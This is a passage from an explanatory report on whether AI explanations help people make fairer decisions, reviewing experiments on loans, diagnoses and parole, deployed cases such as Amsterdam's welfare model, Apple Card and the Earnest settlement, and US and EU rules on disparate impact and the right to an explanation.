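| Parity of the final decisions | -0.13 | -0.10 |

The explanations exposed the direct bias but not the proxy. A bar showing that being female counts towards "late" is easy to recognise as a problem, but a bar for Bryn Mawr College reveals bias only to someone who knows it is a women's college. Yet in both cases, participants with explanations agreed more with the biased model. Each participant judged five women in the first round, so the 13-point fall is equivalent to about two in three participants accepting one fewer woman.

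Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Some who saw the college bars took them as a guide to how good the colleges were. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings. When the model used gender, many people wrote that they had tried to ignore it. They tended to predict that the women they wrote about would repay, or to choose "neutral". The researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model, so some people who noticed the bias and hesitated were counted as accepting it.

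Explanations also made decisions slightly more accurate, by 4 percentage points with gender and 2 with college. This follows from how the researchers built the data. If women in the records repay less often, a person who agrees with the model will be right more often and will accept fewer women. Goyal and colleagues intended the records to represent a history of discrimination, in which case matching them is a poor goal. Someone who accepted the records as accurate would say that the explanations improved lending decisions, so the assessment depends on whether decisions are judged by accuracy or by parity.

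### Disclosing the bias

After the first ten applications, Goyal and colleagues told participants about the four-fifths rule and said that the model had accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men. Some of the people whose model used college also saw a chart of which colleges were associated with women. The rest learned only that a system can discriminate through a proxy, with an example about postal codes and race. Everyone then judged ten more applications. Parity changed by these amounts:

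| What participants learned | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model used gender: the bias | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Model used college: the bias | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Model used college: the bias and its link to college | +0.16 | +0.06 |

Only the changes of 0.10 and 0.16 were statistically significant. Disclosure helped most when people had both the explanation and the chart, presumably because they could then see that a particular applicant lost points for attending a women's college. Their rating of the model's fairness fell by 0.66, and they accepted 10 percentage points more women than before. Without explanations, people who learned about the bias and had the chart also rated the model less fair, but their decisions did not change significantly.

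Explanations had lowered parity by 0.10, and disclosure only brought it back to about the level seen among people who had neither. The difference in parity between people who had both and people who had neither ranged from -0.03 to +0.03, depending on the model and the disclosure. A lender that already shows explanations therefore has good reason to disclose known biases too, but the result gives no reason to expect fairer decisions from adding both when staff currently see only recommendations.

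Disclosure may not account for all of the changes, either. Every participant received some disclosure between the two rounds, and all of them had just answered questions about whether the model was fair to different genders. Those questions alone may have made some people more careful. Disclosure also did not persuade everyone. One participant saw no reason to disagree with the model, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

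Goyal and colleagues note that their main result agrees with the rental study, but they misreport one of its findings. They write that explanations still made people's decisions less fair after the AI was removed, whereas Wang and colleagues found no significant difference at that point.

### Professors, teachers and shifted errors

In the loan study, a person could make decisions more equal by accepting more women, whether or not those women would repay. A measure of equality between groups can therefore improve without any improvement in judgement, as an experiment on job titles shows.

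Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 600 people online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters who search for candidates online need to make this kind of guess, and a woman whom they mistake for a teacher may never hear about a professorship. Participants saw an AI recommendation for each biography and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. The AI's mistakes all followed the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers:

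| Person | AI recommendation | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | Teacher | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Teacher (wrong) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Professor | 1 |
| Man, teacher | Teacher | 1 |
| Man, teacher | Professor (wrong) | 3 |
| Man, professor | Professor | 3 |

The AI is right about 8 of the 14. Schoeffer and colleagues measured fairness by two differences in error rates between women and men. The first is the difference in how often professors are mislabeled as teachers. For the AI alone it is 75 percentage points, because the AI mislabels three of the four female professors and none of the male ones. The second is the difference in how often teachers are mislabeled as professors. It is also 75 points, because the AI mislabels three of the four male teachers and none of the female ones.

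Now suppose a participant overrides the AI twice, once for a woman professor it had misjudged and once for a woman teacher it had judged correctly. The first override is corrective and the second detrimental, so the total stays at 8. But the participant now mislabels two of the four women professors, or 50%, and the first disparity falls to 50 points. They also mislabel one of the three women teachers, or 33%, compared with 75% of the men, so the second disparity falls to 42 points. A more perceptive participant might instead correct the AI about one woman professor and one man teacher:

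| What the participant does | Correct answers | Disparity among professors | Disparity among teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI every time | 8 | 75 points | 75 points |
| Overrides it for one woman professor and one woman teacher | 8 | 50 points | 42 points |
| Overrides it for one woman professor and one man teacher | 10 | 50 points | 50 points |

Judged by the disparities alone, the participant who made a new mistake looks slightly fairer than the one who corrected two old ones.

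The real participants behaved much like the one in the middle row. The researchers had trained two models that made the same recommendations for all 14 biographies but based them on different words. One used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words that indicate gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no explanation.

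People's accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% when explanations highlighted job-related words and 58.0% when they highlighted gendered words. The differences were not significant, and all three figures were close to the AI's own 57%. But people rated the AI as less fair when they saw gendered words (2.54 on a scale of 1 to 5) than when they saw job-related ones (3.53), and they also overrode it more often.

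Without explanations, people mislabelled 41% of women professors and 22% of men professors, a disparity of 19.3 points. Among teachers, they mislabelled men more often than women, by 19.0 points. Highlighting gendered words lowered both disparities, with the one among professors falling to 9.7 points. Highlighting job-related words raised both. People who saw job-related words were less likely to question a recommendation that a man was a professor, whether or not he was one. People who saw gendered words more often overruled a recommendation that a woman was a teacher, whether or not she was one.

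When gendered words were visible, participants mislabelled fewer women professors but somewhat more men professors, so part of the improvement came at men's expense. Someone who wants mistakes to fall equally on both groups may still prefer this result. But it would disappoint an employer who hoped explanations would help its recruiters identify professors, because the recruiters would make about as many mistakes as before.

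Participants who rated the AI as less fair overrode it more often, but they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode about 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. The ratio of corrective to detrimental overrides was about the same at every rating level. Participants rated fairness after finishing the task, so their ratings may partly reflect how often they had already disagreed with the AI.

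The choice of biographies also made these overrides less harmful to accuracy than they would usually be. Twelve of the 14 recommendations followed the stereotype, and six of those were wrong, so a person who overrode them at random would be right half the time. If a more accurate model were right in 80 of 100 such cases, overriding ten of its recommendations at random would, on average, correct two mistakes and create eight.

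### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

The participants in these three experiments were members of the public. Jabbour and co-authors tested whether professionals do better, using 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, in a trial that the medical journal JAMA published in 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes the trial for the University of Michigan, where the researchers work.

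The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The study randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions with or without explanations, and The Hospitalist reports 226 in the first group and 231 in the second. The explanations were heatmaps of the patients' chest X-rays.

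The standard models were reasonably accurate. The researchers deliberately trained others to be biased, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, clinicians were right in about 73% of their assessments. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Clinicians made three assessments per patient, so this drop amounts to about one extra mistake for every three patients.

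Heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the biased models, even when the highlighted area was clearly irrelevant. For the model biased by age, the heatmaps marked areas of low bone density. To recognise the problem, a clinician had to notice that the model was using bone instead of lung, remember that low bone density is common in old age, and conclude that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. A loan officer has to make a similar inference when an explanation cites a women's college, because the officer must recognise the college as a proxy for gender. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

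Clinicians did slightly better when a standard model's predictions came with heatmaps, but the reason is unclear. The heatmaps may have helped them judge the predictions, or may only have made them more inclined to follow a model that was usually right.

The trial measured accuracy but not differences between patient groups, so it does not show how much more often clinicians misdiagnosed older patients than younger ones. But a model that treats age as evidence of pneumonia will concentrate its false alarms among people over 80. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives another example. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn to rate women as lower risk, and clinicians who rely on it could make the disparity worse.

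### The parole study

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried showing decision-makers a model's bias itself, which they may need to see more than the model's best-known features. They asked 48 people in the United States, half Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole to people from the COMPAS records. To remove the patterns in the original data, they copied each criminal history so that it appeared equally often with each race and sex.

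Every participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the AI's racial bias. A line on the chart marked the size of the bias and which group it harmed, and bars showed how much each feature contributed. The study reports how much a participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group came out ahead. The averages, in percentage points, fell with each step:

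| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| AI recommendations and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

The gaps between groups in how often participants denied parole also shrank. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than those people made alone, but they describe the gain over recommendations without a chart as marginal.

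Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that each group received the same advice equally often, and the advice was right only half the time. A random-number generator produced the charts, which showed a large bias in half the cases and a small one in the rest. The charts therefore contained no information about whether to trust a recommendation, so even participants who read them correctly could not have used them to find the AI's mistakes.

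The different numbers of decisions offer a simpler explanation for the shrinking gaps. Someone who treats both groups alike will still be right about one of them more often by luck, and the fewer the decisions, the larger the gap that luck produces. For a person who is right 60% of the time and judges $n$ candidates from each group, the average gap, regardless of direction, is roughly

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

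This gives about 28, 20 and 14 points for 4, 8 and 16 candidates per group. The observed gaps are no larger, so they are about what one would expect from 48 unbiased people. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers would not significantly affect the results, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Chance would also explain why the gap by sex fell as much as the gap by race, even though the charts mentioned only race.

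The study reports one improvement that did not involve a gap. Among candidates whom participants denied parole, the share who later reoffended rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. But these figures are averages of each participant's own rate, which is unstable when a person decides only eight cases and denies parole in a few. Half of the candidates in those eight cases had reoffended and participants were right 60% of the time, so more than half of all denials, pooled across participants, must have been correct. The 45% figure is therefore low partly because of the averaging.

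Participants also found the system less usable with the charts, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for recommendations alone. They identified the size of the displayed bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Their agreement with the AI hardly changed, falling from 59% to 57%. The loan study is better evidence that disclosing a bias can change decisions, because its participants learned about a real bias in the model they were using.

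### What each explanation left people to work out

A person who corrects a biased recommendation has to notice the bias, regard it as a reason to depart from the advice, and know which decisions to change. The explanations in these experiments covered different parts of this task:

| Experiment | What people saw | What they had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Rental bids | The host's race lowered the predicted price | Whether it was fair to use that information |
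| Loans, model using gender | Being a woman counted against the applicant | Which women would repay |
| Loans, model using college | Certain colleges counted against the applicant | That these were women's colleges |
| Biographies | Which words the model had used | Whether the recommendation was wrong |
| Diagnoses | Which parts of the X-ray the model had used | That the model was responding to age |
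| Parole | The size and direction of a simulated bias | Which recommendations were wrong |

Telling people about a proxy removes one obstacle, which is probably why the chart of colleges helped. But a disclosure about groups does not show which individuals the model has misjudged. In the loan study, participants who learned that the model accepted too few women still had to choose which rejected women to accept. They saw applicants one at a time and did not know who else was in the pool.

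Better information could make that choice easier. In the test-score example, an explanation that the blind model relies on the test score would be accurate but would not help an admissions officer. If the college told her that scores in group B are 10 points too low, she could find the 20 qualified people whom the model rejects. None of the five experiments gave people such a correction, so they do not show how well people would use one.

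Even a person who knew the right correction might not be legally allowed to make it. To prevent discrimination, US law bars lenders from considering an applicant's sex, so a loan officer who approved a woman because the model was known to underrate women could be breaking that law.

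## What deployed systems and legal cases show

In the experiments, the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. An institution using a model has to find out which are wrong by investigating people or waiting to see whether they repay their loans. To check for bias, it also needs to know which groups those people belong to.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications an investigator should examine. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators did not automatically reject flagged applicants, but they could demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. Lighthouse Reports later tested the model with the newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review, and described the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare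 fraud algorithm*. Their joint article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, says officials followed the emerging advice on responsible AI and invested heavily in the project.

The model was an Explainable Boosting Machine, which calculates a contribution for each feature and adds them up, so a person can see what raised an applicant's score. Its 15 features did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background, though the designers knew that some might be proxies for these. Any application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

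A person could read the model but could not learn from it how often it flagged people wrongly. The city therefore ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
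| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Chance of a flag for someone who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both results are possible because, judging from the figures, an investigation was warranted for about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones.

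The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. This measure is also easy to check, since it requires re-examining only the people the model flags. But it can hide a difference in error rates. If the city had brought both groups to 15%, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation.

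To correct the model, the city changed the weight of each past case in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse among the other cases. In a hypothetical example with 100 people in each group, an investigation is warranted for 40 Western and 60 non-Western applicants. Weights of 1.25 and 0.83 turn both numbers into 50, so in the weighted data nationality no longer predicts whether an investigation is warranted, and proxies for nationality are less useful to the model.

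Before the correction, people with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. Afterwards the two shares were almost the same. The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. These are the groups more likely to face a needless investigation at each stage:

| | By citizenship | By sex |
|---|---|---|
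| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Little difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The City of Amsterdam had stated in the Dutch register of public algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The early tests supported that claim, but the pilot did not. Nobody has established why the bias reversed.

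The pilot also failed to improve efficiency. It mostly increased the number of investigations, which were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project. The cut-off for flagging was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but there is no clear reason to expect it would have removed the new bias.

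Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and correcting for nationality widened that gap. A more accurate model could still reduce bias on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The proofs about equalized odds and calibration rule out only satisfying every measure completely.

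All these figures depend on investigators' judgments of who warranted investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators were harsher on one group, some people they wrongly judged to warrant investigation would count as correctly flagged.

### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple Card customers complained that they could not get an explanation for their credit limits, and some concluded that the card discriminated against women. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer-service agent could not tell him why. One of Apple's founders reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that set the limits, reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

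Individual couples' credit limits are poor evidence of how a group is treated. A reporter for Fortune (2019) asked her husband to apply, and he got a limit of $7,500 while hers was $20,000, though their credit scores were almost identical. Spouses differ in more than sex, unlike the paired resumes in the language-model studies, and couples with equal limits have little reason to post about them.

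For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed the records of nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, which compares people while holding other characteristics constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or the result of a neutral policy. The bank could also name the factors behind its decision for every person who had complained to the regulator. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit records, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

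The bank had explanations for its decisions but had not given them to its customers. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for setting a low limit. The regulator criticised the lack of transparency and a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal. The bank dropped that rule soon after the complaints. Apple later published the kinds of data behind its decisions and started a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debts, and promises approval to those who complete them. These steps amount to a counterfactual explanation. More than 70,000 people had joined by the time of the regulator's report and nearly 5,000 had gained approval, though some might have qualified later without the programme.

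The customers' distrust was mistaken by the regulator's standard, but that standard compares women and men with the same credit records, and those records may differ by sex. Suppose a bank gives a $15,000 limit to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $5,000 to everyone else. If 80% of husbands and 40% of wives have such a mortgage, the average limits are $13,000 and $9,000, yet a regression that holds mortgages constant would show no difference between the sexes. The report gives no average limits or approval rates, so a reader cannot tell whether Apple Card had a gap of this kind. The regulator acknowledges that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination.

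The proposal for "Affirmative Information" suggests that better information about applicants might reduce such a gap. Goldman Sachs tried something similar by offering to consider the Apple purchases of people with little or no credit history. It ended the experiment because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

### Disclosures in Rotterdam and Austria

In 2018, Rotterdam began scoring welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. Outsiders later found a bias that the city had not looked for. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe the system as biased and recount how Lighthouse Reports tested the model on anonymised data about residents, using information obtained through a request to the city. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The French benefits agency, CNAF, also confirmed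 that it had never audited its model for bias.

Sometimes a model's weights alone show that it treats groups differently. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh) discusses a model that Austria's public employment service designed to predict whether a job seeker would find work. Being a woman, having care responsibilities and lacking European citizenship all lowered the predicted chance. People with a predicted chance between 25% and 66% would get support, on the assumption that those above that range did not need it and those below it were unlikely to benefit.

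Even such an explicit weight does not show how many women lose support. If being a woman lowers the prediction by 3 percentage points, a woman who would otherwise be at 27% drops to 24% and loses support, but one who would otherwise be at 68% drops to 65% and gains it. The effect on women as a group depends on how many are near each boundary.

Fahimi and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such a weight might appear. The data may misrepresent people because of structural inequality, an error the developer can correct. Alternatively, the data may accurately reflect an unjust labour market, and the remedy is then mostly outside the model. Paola Lopez, whose distinction they adopt, argues that accurate predictions of this kind could reveal where help is needed, in which case the same weight could justify giving women more support instead of less.

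### Credit refusals and the Earnest settlement

A US lender must give specific reasons when it refuses credit, and Massachusetts accused the student-loan company Earnest of giving wrong ones. Earnest settled for $2.5 million in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them, and no court ruled on them.

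Earnest used a scorecard for student loan refinancing, with variables and weights that people had chosen. Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default on their loans. The office alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects.

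The refusal letters could also be inaccurate, even though the scorecard was simple enough to read. Employees picked reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific one, the application went to an employee who could not see why the lending model had refused it and had to infer the reason.

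Accurate letters would not have revealed the racial disparity either. Here are invented figures for a lender that gives each refused applicant the one true reason:

| Reason for refusal | 1,000 white applicants | 1,000 Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Debts too high | 100 | 100 |
| Default rate at the applicant's college | 50 | 150 |
| All refusals | 150 | 250 |

If a Black applicant and a white applicant are both refused because of their colleges, they get the same letter, and it gives the correct reason. Only someone who has all the letters and knows the applicants' race can see that the college variable accounts for the whole gap of 10 percentage points between Black and white applicants. They would then need repayment records to judge whether the variable predicts default well enough to justify its use.

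The reason for a refusal can sometimes reveal possible bias directly. Until June 2023, the lender Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, before assessing their ability to repay. The Massachusetts Attorney General's office alleged that this rule risked discrimination by national origin. An applicant who learned of the rule would have had grounds to challenge it without seeing anyone else's file.

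Underwriters' discretion was another source of unequal treatment. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the models. They had a five-page list of factors but no written policy on how to balance them. An underwriter might, for example, offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. The office alleged that applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different outcomes, and that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate the underwriters' decisions. An accurate explanation of that model would describe the underwriters' habits without showing whether those habits were sound.

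The settlement requires annual fair-lending tests and an inventory of models. Earnest must also keep records of each applicant's inputs, prediction, decision and price, and of any later default. The required records do not include race or sex, which someone would have to add to compare groups. It is unclear how much Earnest reduced the disparity by dropping the default rate from its models. The office names school rank and degree type as other inputs to Earnest's models, and in the consumer-lending study, removing the features most closely tied to a disparity left most of it in place.

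### US rules on disparate impact

The Massachusetts office argued that using the default rate breached federal credit law because of its unequal effects. In an April 2026 rule, the CFPB removed the effects test, which had recognised that argument, from the federal regulation. It also stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The National Consumer Law Center says the test dated from 1977 and links its removal to a 2025 executive order telling agencies to stop using disparate impact.

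The new rule has been in force since July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May, arguing that the CFPB has no power to abolish a liability that the statute allows. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027, and the blog expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. The October lawsuit, a separate case in Massachusetts, also challenges the rule's limits on special-purpose credit programmes, Rouzer notes. Lenders could use these programmes to help groups that had faced discrimination, but may no longer define them by race, national origin or sex.

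The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. In January, the federal housing department proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact regulations under that law (HUD, 2026). But courts have recognised disparate-impact claims under the act, so the liability would remain, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's alert *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). A mortgage lender can therefore still face a claim that a credit-card company would not face under the revised federal credit rule.

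States can set their own rules, but lenders are contesting these too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the industry argues the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A similar conflict arose in the test-score example, where the most direct way to equalise outcomes was to use group membership.

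Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit, but the federal government is giving up some of the evidence that would put those reasons in context. The CFPB will no longer use statistical analyses of disparate impact under the credit law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). In May the agency also removed prices, reasons for denial, and detailed categories of race and ethnicity from the data it collects on small-business loans. Outsiders could have used those data to count how often lenders gave each reason to each group.

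### European rights to an explanation

European law gives people a broader right to ask how an automated decision was made. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that data protection law entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

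When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system in a decision, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people seriously affected the right to ask it what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. High-risk systems include many used for credit, hiring and public benefits. The act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems.

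Such an explanation would let the woman in Austria check whether the company had used the wrong address or an old debt, and learn what might change the result. If it named her sex as a factor, she would have direct evidence of unequal treatment. But an explanation can give a true counterfactual about income and omit one about sex, as with Bob's explanation to Alice. And if the company used her address, she could not tell from her own file whether people of her ethnic background lived disproportionately at addresses that lowered the score.

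Someone checking a system for bias needs other people's data, which the law protects. Amsterdam could not give journalists individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports suggests this arrangement as a model for other audits. However, the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

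Fahimi and colleagues accept that an explanation can give a person a starting point for a legal claim, but say its value depends on whether anyone provides it, what resources the recipient has, and the limits of the explanation methods. A regulator or a civil-rights group is better placed than one applicant to collect and compare many explanations.

### Limits of the cases

None of these cases tested what would have happened without an explanation. Amsterdam did not build an opaque version of its model for comparison, and it stopped using the old process during the pilot, so it could not compare the model with caseworkers over the same period. Apple's customers might have become less suspicious after the bank improved its explanations or the regulator announced its findings, but the report includes no survey of their opinions.

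The cases are also an unusual selection. Regulators examined Apple Card because well-known people complained publicly, and most of those who complained to the regulator had previously had little trouble getting credit. People who expect to be refused may never complain. Journalists could study Amsterdam's system in detail because the city released its code and documents immediately. Lighthouse Reports had spent more than a year trying to get similar material elsewhere, so the best-documented system may come from one of the most careful institutions.

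Earnest's settlement agreement doesn't give refusal rates by race, so people outside the case can't tell from it whether the college variable affected many applicants or few.

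## How studies and audits can hide these failures

Researchers and auditors can conclude that explanations make a system fairer without checking whether its decisions became fairer. They may measure something else, such as people's opinions, or look at too few decisions to detect a difference.

### The survey of 175 articles

Deck and colleagues examined what researchers claim about explanations and fairness, and on what evidence. They searched the Scopus database and preprints for articles from 2016 onwards that mentioned explanation, fairness and AI, and found 1,003 records as of September 2022. After reading the abstracts and then the full texts they kept 122, and by following references they reached 175. They then extracted the explicit claims, noted the evidence for each, and sorted them into seven groups:

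| Claim: explanations... | An objection in the survey |
|---|---|
| Help achieve fairness in general | People can understand a model completely and still find it unfair |
| Help people report whether a model is fair | A low weight on a sensitive feature does not guarantee equal outcomes |
| Help people find the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on the definition of fairness built into the method |
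| Help people reduce unfairness | Removing group differences from a model can favour the majority |
| Help people judge fairness | Companies can choose misleading explanations |
| Make systems seem fairer | Ratings can rise even when the system is unfair |
| Help people apply their own idea of fairness | People often rely on AI advice too much or too little |

The survey identifies three common faults. Many claims are vague, as when Arrieta and co-authors wrote in 2020 that explainability could "reach and guarantee fairness" without specifying what kind of fairness or for whom. Other articles treat any reliance on a sensitive feature as unfair but give no moral reason. That standard makes sense only if differences between groups come from personal choices rather than structural disadvantage. Finally, some claims overstate what explanation methods can do. Dimanov and co-authors showed in 2020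 that someone can alter a model so that a sensitive feature appears less important while the outcomes become less equal.

Deck and colleagues accept that explanations have some benefits. Some evidence suggests that they make people feel better informed. When people already agree on which features are legitimate, explanations can help check whether a model relies on them. Counterfactuals can also help compare how hard it is for each group to reverse a refusal.

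The survey's search ended before most of the experiments on assisted decisions appeared, but two later reviews cover related questions. Popoola and Sheppard study whether explanations themselves treat groups equally. They found no existing measure of whether every group can understand and act on explanations equally well, and they propose a six-step audit that starts with automated measures and ends by checking that people can interpret the explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. Explanations improved people's performance only slightly compared with AI advice alone, and the reported gains were larger in studies whose methods had a higher risk of bias.

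### Measures that miss a disparity

A study that measures only how fair people think a system is can miss unfair outcomes. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), published by the Brookings Institution, found that people rated hiring algorithms as fairer when the algorithms were described as ignoring characteristics such as age, gender and race. In the test-score example, a college might therefore improve its fairness ratings by switching to the blind model, even though that model rejects 40% of the qualified applicants in group B.

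The results of a fairness survey also depend on who answers it. In *For Me or Against Me?*, participants rated decisions by an AI system or a human resources manager. An unfavourable decision lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points and the AI's by 0.89. A company that surveyed only rejected applicants might conclude that its AI seemed fairer than its managers, while a survey of successful applicants would show no clear difference. Neither survey would measure how the AI or the managers treated women and men.

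A company that judges explanations by its ratings also has a reason to choose uninformative ones. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by John-Mathews (2022), who calls an explanation's ability to reveal an unfair incident its "denunciatory power". Providers have an incentive to pick the explanation with the least denunciatory power, because it attracts the fewest complaints.

Measuring accuracy is better than relying on opinions, but an average can still hide a disparity. Daish and colleagues note that two well-known lines of work on explained advice measured accuracy and trust but not fairness. Haag's review likewise combines results on task performance, which do not show whether every group gained equally. For example, loan officers judging 100 women and 100 men might be right about 75 of each without explanations, and about 72 women and 84 men with them. Accuracy would rise from 75%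 to 78%, but a 12-point gap would open between the groups. In the biographies experiment, explanations changed the disparities between women and men while overall accuracy barely changed. An explanation tool's average fidelity can also hide differences between groups.

Some researchers define fairness as low attribution to sensitive features. Deck and colleagues quote Ignatiev and co-authors (2020), who call an algorithm fair if it does not explicitly use protected features. They also describe a method by Alves and co-authors that uses LIME to check whether a model relies on sensitive features. If it does, the method drops those features and combines the resulting models. Alves and co-authors reported that the combined model depended less on sensitive features. But approval rates might be as unequal as before, and the career-gap model would pass such a check.

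The wording of a question can also help people notice a bias that they would otherwise miss. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes two friends who request the same taxi ride and see fares of 320 and 250 taka. Respondents first judge whether the pricing is fair. The next question is "Why do you think this is unfair?", and the options are four criticisms followed by "I think this is fair". Respondents also learn the friend's fare, which a passenger would not normally see, so their answers may show what people think of unequal prices but not whether passengers would discover them. If Adebayo and colleagues had warned everyone in their dog-breed experiment about the planted signals, they would not have discovered that the explanations failed people who received no warning.

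Simulated explanations, such as the randomly generated charts in the parole study, are useful for testing how people react to a display because the researcher controls everything in it. They cannot show whether real explanations help people find a real model's mistakes. Experiments with online crowd workers could underestimate what an explanation reveals to professionals, since a loan officer may know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college when a crowd worker does not. They could also overestimate how carefully staff read explanations when processing hundreds of files. The trial with hospital clinicians avoided this uncertainty by recruiting people who make such diagnoses at work.

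### How many cases an audit needs

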